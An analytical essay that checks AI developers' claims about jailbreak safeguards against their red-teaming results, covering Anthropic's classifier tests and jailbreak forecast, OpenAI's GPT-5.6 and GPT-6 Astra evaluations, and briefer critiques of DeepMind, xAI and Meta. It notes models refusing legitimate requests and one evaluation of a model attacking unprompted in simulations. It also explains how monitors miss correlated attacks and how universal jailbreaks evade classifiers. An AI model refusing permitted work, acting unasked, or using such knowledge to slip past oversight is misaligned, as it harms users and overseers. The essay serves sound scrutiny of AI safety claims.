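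In the post announcing the new protections, Anthropic also says they aren't meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. In a footnote to the longer report, it adds that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Yet its claim to have met the standard refers to all the model's "CBRN-related capabilities". For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, that claim must therefore have rested mainly on the older protections, such as refusal training.

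The exclusions leave one main target, which Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Such a jailbreak must keep most of the model's ability, so that the model's answers remain detailed, helpful and correct. It must also work across questions in the domain (a majority of them, according to the executive summary). Anthropic adds that both properties are matters of degree.

The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. A prompt that got vague answers to prohibited requests in every domain would meet that definition. But it wouldn't be highly effective under Anthropic's definition, so the company could truthfully report finding no highly effective universal jailbreak.

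### What the tests showed

The main new safeguard was a set of language models called Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses.

To test an earlier version, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader scored each answer by the details it contained and gave participants feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

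These results suggest that few people have the skill to break the classifiers, but they don't suggest that doing so takes very long. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, and Anthropic assumes an attacker has weeks or months. The average also covers only the people who succeeded. But the successful methods weren't easy to reuse. Even after answering seven questions, people needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right.

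The number of people who broke the classifiers might be higher than reported under Anthropic's definition. A highly effective universal jailbreak has to work for a majority of questions, or at least five of the eight here, but Anthropic reports only how many people got answers to all eight.

Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It writes that a model without safeguards scored "consistently much higher" for detail than the jailbroken one, but its table shows an exception on the second question, where the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded ones 4.4. On the other seven questions, the jailbroken answers scored 59% to 75% as high as the unguarded ones. Anthropic acknowledges that much of this gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore don't show how much detail participants could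 have extracted by continuing.

In an earlier study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 red-teamers to attack a prototype, and participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, extracted about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. If all 405 took part, they spent an average of about seven hours each, far less than the 33 hours that the fastest successful participant needed in the public challenge.

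#### The gap between the tested and deployed classifiers

Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness of this evidence, which is that people attacked earlier classifiers and not the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them easier to get past, and Anthropic says the deployed system might be less robust than the results imply. The public challenge also used questions about chemical weapons, while the deployed classifiers covered biological ones.

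To narrow the gap, Anthropic tested the release candidate, the version it was about to deploy, against attacks from an earlier bug bounty. These attacks had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. This is good evidence that the new version was no worse than the prototype against known attacks, but it doesn't show how long the new version would hold out against people who could study it and adapt.

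Anthropic's most impressive figure comes from another automated test, in which the release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 items and let about 30 through. Anthropic made all 10,000 by altering just 25 biology questions with known jailbreak techniques.

A 99.7% block rate is compatible with a universal jailbreak. Suppose Anthropic had applied 400 techniques to each of the 25 questions, making 10,000 items. If one technique had worked on every question and all the others had failed, only 25 items would have got through, and the classifiers would still have blocked 99.75%. With the same 10,000 items, the published rate could also reflect 30 unrelated failures, some of which may have given no useful answer. Anthropic could easily tell these cases apart by counting the failures for each technique, but it published only the overall rate.

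The release candidate blocked much lower shares of two public question sets that researchers use to estimate dangerous knowledge, 64.6% of WMDP and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic says it didn't expect 100%, because both sets leave out the most hazardous material to avoid spreading it. Many of the items may therefore have been harmless enough to answer. This explanation is reasonable and makes the low figures less worrying, but it also makes them weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic doesn't say what rate it did expect, so readers can't tell what would have been too low or too high. The classifiers blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack.

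#### What a jailbreak gave novices

A small test in the last appendix may be the most informative, because it measured what people gained from a jailbreak rather than how often the classifiers blocked something. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight could only search the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had developed.

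The plans from the jailbreak group were no better than those from the internet group, even though technical problems led Anthropic to give the jailbreak group an extra day. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks. But the large gap between the jailbreak group and the unguarded group supports its claim that getting past the classifiers doesn't always give an attacker the model's full capabilities.

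The same trial is slight evidence against Anthropic's assumption about the attacker, since a model without safeguards improved people's plans within two days. But a better plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic later wrote that every participant in a similar trial with Opus 4 had made critical errors.

### "1 day out of 5–10, or less"

Anthropic makes the most testable statement in its 2025 report near the end, where it predicts that people will typically be able to find a highly effective universal jailbreak on the open internet "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". One day out of 5–10 is about 37 to 73 days a year. Because of "or less", the forecast fails only if such jailbreaks are available on more than about 73 days a year.

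Most of the terms are clear enough to check. "Publicly known" means that someone can readily find the jailbreak by searching the internet for words like "jailbreak", so an outsider could prove one was available by saving a copy of the page. The main difficulty is deciding which jailbreaks are "highly effective". In a footnote, Anthropic says one might still qualify if it weakened the model only slightly, and that it is "often unclear" whether this is so. Anthropic also doesn't say over what period to count the days.

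The forecast depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long Anthropic takes to stop them. If each repair takes ten days and no two overlap, Anthropic could have seven public jailbreaks a year and stay within its limit of 73 days. If each repair takes 30 days, it could have only two.

Anthropic had some evidence that it could fix vulnerabilities quickly. It trained a classifier on variations it generated from jailbreaks in the first half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more of the harmless items in one set of difficult biology questions, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before. Both halves of the prompts came from the same red-teaming, so the attacks were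 probably similar. Anthropic expected that developing defenses against fundamentally new attacks would take weeks or months.

#### How the forecast compares with "greatly reduce risk"

In the executive summary, Anthropic says its safeguards "greatly reduce risk" from public jailbreaks but doesn't mention the forecast. It also omits the forecast from the announcement, where it says only that tests suggest the classifiers can "substantially reduce jailbreaking success". A reader of either text would be unlikely to guess that ten weeks a year with a working public jailbreak would be consistent with Anthropic's expectations.

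Both statements can be true. Anthropic says that highly effective jailbreaks were publicly available for most models without such classifiers. If attackers could previously have used one every day, the forecast amounts to at least an 80% cut in the number of days when one works. But the risk may not fall by the same proportion. Anthropic's assumed attacker needs weeks or months of guidance, and 73 consecutive days would provide that. If the same 73 days were split into dozens of short periods, the attacker would repeatedly have to stop and wait for a new method. Anthropic doesn't say which pattern it expects.

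Anthropic also doesn't commit to any particular action if the forecast fails. If jailbreaks turn out to be available "far more frequently", it thinks it will very likely notice and "consider costly remediations".

### What became of the forecast

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic quoted the forecast in full and compared it with what had happened since the classifiers launched in May 2025. It knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak in that time. As far as it could tell, there had therefore been zero days with one, much better than the forecast allowed for.

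This is a success, although it depends on how well Anthropic searched. Anthropic hired companies to look for public jailbreaks and monitor black markets. They found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces either, but Anthropic admits they may have failed to get into the right ones. It didn't publish a record of the searches. GovAI points out that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

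Anthropic found jailbreaks privately, through its bug bounty and outside red-teaming, and reported that they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It didn't say how many there were or how long the repairs took. The delays didn't undermine the forecast while every jailbreak stayed private, but a leaked one would have remained usable for longer than Anthropic had planned.

Anthropic checked the forecast but didn't renew it, concluding only that such jailbreaks "are rare". After a result of zero, it could have set a lower numerical limit. Instead, readers can't tell from "rare" how many days would be too many.

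Several other claims also changed between the two reports, mostly becoming weaker.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective public jailbreaks | Available "1 day out of 5–10, or less" | "rare" |
| An attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone | "unlikely" | "plausible", though red-teamers find few |
| An attacker exploits a trusted user's exemption | "overall unlikely" | "overall unlikely, though not implausible" |
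| Theft of the model's weights | Very challenging for "the vast majority" of attackers | Very challenging for "the majority" |
| Effect of universal jailbreaks on the quality of answers | All appeared to make them worse | Most jailbreaks appear to, based on "limited testing" |
| Benefit of the safeguards if short interactions are enough | "significant risk reduction" | "meaningful risk reduction" |

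Anthropic doesn't comment on these changes, and some may be accidental. The change from "unlikely" to "plausible" was probably deliberate, because Anthropic rewrote the argument around it. In 2025 it had argued that an attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before bug bounty hunters and everyone else did. thezvi later noted that, by Anthropic's account, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. If one skilled team can find jailbreaks that others miss, an attacker might too.

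The exemptions had also become a larger concern. Anthropic disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them, and said it expected to grant more. It still rated its own contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

In February Anthropic also said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which uses slower and more accurate classifiers, because the results hadn't been actionable enough. In 2025 it had described this monitoring as a way to measure how often people discovered jailbreaks. Meanwhile, Anthropic had strengthened its bug bounty, which now had a top reward of $45,000, up from $26,000, and more than 100 active participants a month. It also said that it generally ran a dedicated bounty before deploying a significantly changed classifier, which addresses the biggest weakness of the 2025 evidence. In its post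 on the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic reported that they had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In a footnote to the 2025 forecast, Anthropic wrote that if the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such periods to be rare, and repeated the footnote in February 2026.

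Anthropic didn't know at the time that the classifiers had been off for months in one part of its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's disclosure, in its August risk report, that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms contractors use to give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

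This doesn't refute the forecast as Anthropic worded it, because the access wasn't public. It is also unclear whether this fits the footnote, which requires the model to have answered harmful questions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the others from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. But Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got hired as a red-teamer, and even if all 30 were harmless, up to one in ten of the other red-teaming transcripts could have been a problem.

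The gap is stronger evidence against another part of the 2025 argument, the expectation that Anthropic would notice failures. Anthropic had promised to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. By February it was regularly sending the same prompts to its own platform and to those of Amazon and Google, but according to The Next Web it hadn't thought of the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, and it has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

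Anthropic had also promised in February to return to slow repairs in its next risk report. Coverage of the August report by The Next Web and thezvi doesn't mention repair times or a new availability forecast, and thezvi says the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier material. Anyone citing "1 day out of 5–10" as Anthropic's current expectation should first check whether the August report restates it.

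## Comparing other developers' wording with test results

Developers other than Anthropic rarely publish a forecast that later events could prove wrong. To judge their claims, a reader has to compare the wording with the developers' own test results and with the results of outside attacks on the same models. OpenAI provides the most material because it describes its tests at length and has let the UK AI Security Institute attack its safeguards. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed far less when a critic examined their claims in 2025.

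Four mismatches between claims and tests recur. Developers present a patch as a solution, use tests with fixed prompts as evidence about attackers who adapt, apply old results to new models, and reach conclusions without saying what result would have changed them.

### GPT-5.6 and what a patch proves

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the safeguards "our most robust yet" and says it implemented them "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The second phrase literally states a purpose, but most readers will take it to mean that the safeguards do sufficiently minimize the risks.

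OpenAI's largest test was an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added mitigations.

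This test is better than most because it measures how much useful work an attacker gets from the whole system, not just how often the model refuses. But the 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it designed the fix. The result is good evidence that the patch worked, though it doesn't show much about whether the safeguards will stop the next jailbreak. OpenAI words the result accurately by adding "for this attack", but a reader could easily think it applies to the safeguards as a whole.

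The UK institute's results on the same model show why that would be a mistake. The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to each round's findings. In every round up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's capabilities intact.

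Each round after the first in effect tested a system that OpenAI had just repaired. The repairs may well have stopped the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute still got past the safeguards every time. OpenAI says that by the launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the reported jailbreaks. This is a weaker claim than the one it makes about four private red-teaming organizations, all of whose findings it says it had mitigated. OpenAI doesn't report a retest of the last repairs, and the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

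OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. The institute's experts needed a few hours, which doesn't sound considerable, but the institute had inside information, as it did when it tested ChatGPT agent, and could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Someone without this information would probably need longer, and OpenAI doesn't say how much longer. It could find out by giving an equally skilled team only the access that customers have.

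The institute's findings also bear on OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn has to put in much more effort and gets worse work from the model. This argument is sensible, but it implies that the most serious failures are universal jailbreaks that keep working through long tasks, and the institute found such jailbreaks. OpenAI nevertheless writes that if an attacker completes one step towards harm, the safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". OpenAI has other defenses, such as banning accounts, but the jailbreak results don't support such a categorical statement.

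#### How much a monitor's misses matter

OpenAI also reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test.

Whether that is good enough depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose an attacker has to send ten messages that the monitor should catch, and each has a 19.4% chance of being missed. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is 0.194¹⁰, or less than one in ten million. But a universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, so the chance of ten misses could be nearly as high as the chance of one. The recall figure doesn't show which case applies. The institute's success on long tasks suggests that the misses aren't always independent.

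The phrase "most robust yet" also doesn't show how results varied between layers of safeguards. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI acknowledged was a slight regression. The whole system could still have improved, because OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This comparison shows that the new safeguards are stricter, but it doesn't measure how much harmful activity they miss, and some of the activity they block is harmless.

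### When "raises the bar" is true and "robust" isn't

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, though only for certain categories of malicious request. The institute also says that the strength of safeguards varies between models, and that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

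A developer could truthfully cite the 40-fold difference to show that safeguards have raised the bar. But a comparison doesn't show that the better-protected model is robust. The difference would be 40-fold if the weaker model took 15 minutes to break and the stronger one 10 hours, but also if they took 10 hours and ten working weeks.

Two later results make it harder to rely on the trend. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, expert hours alone no longer measure what an attacker needs. A developer would also have to report the computing power, the number of requests and how many accounts it would probably ban during the attack. In July, the institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. It had special access and was testing for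 cyber misuse, so the results don't show that the trend has reversed, but they do show that nobody should cite the 40-fold difference as if it applied to every new model and every kind of harm.

OpenAI patched the institute's seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent in 2025. The patches were worth making, and they may have made attacks harder. But after a year of improvements, the institute could still break OpenAI's newest model in every round.

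The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a less visible role in testing safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists CAISI as an outside evaluator of the model's biology and cyber capabilities, and CAISI and the UK institute have jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Such capability tests don't measure how hard a model is to misuse, so readers who see that a government body "tested" a model may want to check whether it tested the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

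### GPT-6 Astra: fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cyber capability, so more depends on the claim about its safeguards. Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the same post, it said the safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attack hardened targets from start to finish. This wording specifies the harm clearly, but not how an evaluator would recognize robust prevention.

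OpenAI hedged less as the launch approached. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" and says "We know this" from offline tests and red-teaming. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to the decision by the company's leadership that the safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

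OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also shows the results for biology, and includes two cheaper models that OpenAI released later that month. All the tests were of each model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use.

| Jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
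|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models that it had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. A newer model would look much better on these prompts even if it were no more robust overall. However, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize one attacker's style.

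A model can also get a high refusal rate by refusing too much, and one that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The more serious limitation is that the prompts are fixed, whereas a real attacker can retry. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past them at least once, and the classifiers would then have to stop the attack.

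OpenAI ran a second test that deals with this better. Its attackers held conversations with the model, adjusted their strategy after each answer and could make several attempts. Astra got credit only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt. It did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. This is much better evidence for the safety overview's claim that Astra is more robust "across longer trajectories". Unfortunately, the announcement used the number from the fixed set, and most readers will remember that one.

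#### What the whole system withstood

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards in place. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. But searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the success rate after the fixes, so it disclosed less about these fixes than it did about the best attack in the GPT-5.6 card.

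Four private organizations also tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock a wide enough range of behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how well the model still performed. A narrow jailbreak that helped with one important step might therefore not have counted. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the organizations spent. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and this applies to jailbreak testing too.

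The safeguards section of the card reports no jailbreak test by a government institute. This is the most important gap in the evidence that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, because the UK AI Security Institute was the tester most likely to prove that claim wrong. It had broken the previous model in every round, while the problems found by private organizations had all been fixed before launch. The institute may not have had time to test Astra's safeguards, or may have tested them later. On 28 September it published an evaluation of Astra, but this covered attacks the model carried out in simulations without being asked, not users getting past its safeguards.

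#### Two measurements of biology refusals

OpenAI and an outside group both tested how Astra responds to biology prompts. OpenAI tested the model without monitors and found that it responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested a version with safeguards. It found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and gave substantive answers to the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2%.

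The results are compatible. The prompts differed, and SecureBio may want a model to refuse requests that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio also notes that answers vary considerably in risk. But its figure shows that Astra's refusal rate depends on which requests count as dangerous, while someone who read only the 99.8% would expect Astra to refuse nearly all dangerous requests. The improvement also came with more refusals of harmless requests, as Astra allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's, down from 99%.

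#### How much depends on vetting users

Under its default settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. For vetted users of the Daybreak Blue program, it completed 92%. The restrictions therefore make a large difference to people who ask openly, including defenders with good reasons to ask. They also make the vetting an essential safeguard. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model, so a full test of its claim would need to measure how easily an attacker could get or steal a trusted account.

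### Old results and new models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it covered them in an appendix to the Astra card. It treated both as High capability in biology and cyber, and wrote that it had implemented "the same set of safeguards" as for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It referred readers to the July card for a description of those safeguards.

OpenAI did run new jailbreak tests on the two models, and the models refused far more than their predecessors. The other layers are harder to assess. OpenAI says it has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. "The same set of safeguards" can therefore mean the same design with different classifiers, and a test of the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol is only indirect evidence about those on GPT-6 Sol. The July evidence, if applied to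 the new models, includes the UK institute's universal jailbreaks as well as OpenAI's 0%.

OpenAI generally treated its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer, though it tested Pro separately in some cases. This is reasonable for measures such as how often the model refuses, but less so for how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, because the extra computing power might make the answers more useful to an attacker.

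Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card the day after releasing it to add information about safeguards for the version that other companies build into their own products. Someone checking a claim about that version needs the updated card and should note its date.

### A conclusion without a criterion

Some claims come without even an outdated test. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, OpenAI says it is treating the model as High capability in cyber and biology and "implementing appropriate safeguards". The word "appropriate" shows that OpenAI approves of the safeguards, but not why.

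Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, made a broader version of this complaint twice in 2025. He first criticized the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The models often scored well on biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but the companies usually didn't explain why they found such scores reassuring or what score would have changed their minds. A few months later, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he wrote that the companies had claimed one generation of models wasn't dangerous but "certainly didn't show that".

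His second analysis covered the safeguards that developers came to rely on instead. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but not a complete argument that the models were safe. He also said it was unclear whether the companies always kept their safeguards on. He was right to doubt this, because Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running on its contractors' traffic at the time.

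OpenAI has since corrected much of what he criticized about capability tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI states "indicative thresholds" for many of its biology tests and explains how it chose them. For a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures, it set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%. For three new tests of more advanced capabilities, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set the thresholds, and Astra fell short of all three. OpenAI also explains that it retired an older test because early versions of the model could work out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable.

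Thresholds help only if the tests are good. In a review of the GPT-5.5 card, Mowshowitz called the testing "pretty thin" and wasn't confident that it would have revealed new dangerous capabilities. But a critic can at least argue that a threshold of 36.4% is too high or that the test measures the wrong skill.

OpenAI hasn't done the same for safeguards. The public summary in the Astra card doesn't state what share of SecureBio's requests the model had to refuse, how many new jailbreaks would have delayed the launch, or how much dangerous traffic the monitor could miss. OpenAI may well have such numbers, since its framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

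Stein-Perlman's complaint about security also still applies. In 2025 he found that OpenAI claimed to have sufficiently minimized the risk without saying which attackers its security could keep out. In the Astra card OpenAI describes more measures, including encrypting the model's files and isolating its networks, but it still doesn't say which attackers they would keep out.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

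Stein-Perlman's 2025 analysis also covered Google DeepMind and xAI. His criticisms show that a developer can claim to have acted while disclosing very little, though they may not apply to either company's latest reports, since both have released newer models.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and acknowledged that the model might have dangerous capabilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the company used classifiers, but its report contained almost no information about its safeguards. In the report, the company didn't say that the classifiers block harmful answers or how well they resist attack, so readers have almost no claim to compare with test results.

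DeepMind was more specific about security. It said it had reached SL2, the level its own framework recommended, on a scale that runs up to SL5. Stein-Perlman found this entirely credible but thought the model needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and others might then publish them. DeepMind had a criterion and probably met it, so the dispute was about whether the criterion was strict enough, which a claim that a company "follows its framework" can't settle.

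xAI made bolder claims about Grok 4, from July 2025. It said it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons, without explaining what the filters were or how well they worked. It also said that even without filters its models "refuse almost all harmful requests", answering 0% of them normally and 1% with a jailbreak. Yet Stein-Perlman reported that the model didn't refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have intended this and that its safeguards might be narrow but effective. If so, "almost all harmful requests" rests on a definition of "harmful" that excludes some questions about a notorious chemical weapon, and few readers would guess that.

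xAI also got the 1% using a jailbreak it chose itself, and an attacker could use a different one. The test was probably one of those that xAI mistakenly ran only in English. The multilingual test for Grok 4.20 is better evidence about ordinary users around the world, but it consists of single requests, so it is no better as evidence about someone who keeps adapting over a long conversation.

xAI's statement about security was the most testable of all these claims. It said its standards were sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This names the attacker, and a single theft by a criminal group would refute it. But xAI gave no evidence, and Stein-Perlman considered the claim very implausible, since even Google doesn't claim to be that secure. A claim can be perfectly testable and still give readers no reason to believe it.

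Meta's report on Muse Spark separates the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, which Samadi noted as an advantage. This separation works only if the first measurement is accurate. Stein-Perlman described an earlier case in which other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests and got better results from the model, raising its score on one set from 5% to 100%. He didn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's test couldn't have shown that. If a developer underestimates what its model can do without safeguards, it will also underestimate how strong the safeguards need to be.

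### Open-weight models

Developers who publish a model's weights have fewer ways to justify a safeguard claim, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal training or run the model without a classifier. These developers have to argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to matter, or that it never learned the dangerous material.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of the second approach. It examined open-weight models that predict or design proteins and had been trained without hazardous data. It found this filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training on new data. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because these were specialized biological models. But the wording would be a good example for developers to copy, since it covers both what the safeguard achieves and how it might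 fail. Calling the filtering only "effective" would be accurate for the released model, but perhaps not for the same model after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

Open-weight models also limit how long other developers' safeguards can matter. In July 2026 the institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So even if a closed model's safeguards work perfectly, an attacker may be able to get similar help with cyberattacks from an open-weight model in about half a year. The safeguards still give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but a developer that claims to have prevented a kind of harm should say how long it expects the claim to remain true.

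### Why developers withhold detail

OpenAI describes its public account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. It also keeps its biological threat scenarios private because it considers them an information hazard, though it has shown them to selected outsiders for feedback.

These are good reasons to withhold some information. A description of a working jailbreak would help people misuse the model. A detailed threat scenario might too, which is why Anthropic also keeps its own private. Even the exact wording of a blocking policy could help them, which is presumably why OpenAI considers knowing it an advantage for its testers.

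The reasons apply much less to results. An attacker learns little from the number of hours a test took, the score that would have delayed a launch, or whether anyone retested a repair. A very low number of hours might encourage some people to try, but customers and governments need to know it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that developers can publish such results safely. One paragraph of it disclosed that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round, roughly how quickly it found them, what they were good for, and that more were likely, without revealing how any of them worked.

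## Worked example: the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it down three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and a well-known jailbreaker had publicly claimed to have bypassed them too. Anthropic maintained throughout that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The dispute was mostly about lesser failures, specifically whether getting minor help that the safeguards were meant to block counts as a jailbreak, and who decides what is minor.

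### What testers had found by the launch

Anthropic's launch-post claim that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" was based on four sets of cyber tasks in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic reports results for a fifth set, ExploitBench, on which the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic doesn't say how much the model had achieved by then, so the claim may be too strong for this set.

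The most quoted number from the launch was over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Most of those hours were spent on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. People made about 100,000 attempts against that model in Anthropic's public competition, which Anthropic believed amounted to "on the order of" 1,000 hours. Only Anthropic's private competition used Fable 5 itself, and by 5 June it had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

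A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds. Many were probably quick tries, which poorly represent an attacker who works on one method for days. At the same rate, the private submissions would add up to only about 20 hours of testing on the actual product, although the people in that competition may well have worked more slowly. Anthropic admits that participants lacked some tools a real attacker would have, and that the safeguards on the two models weren't identical.

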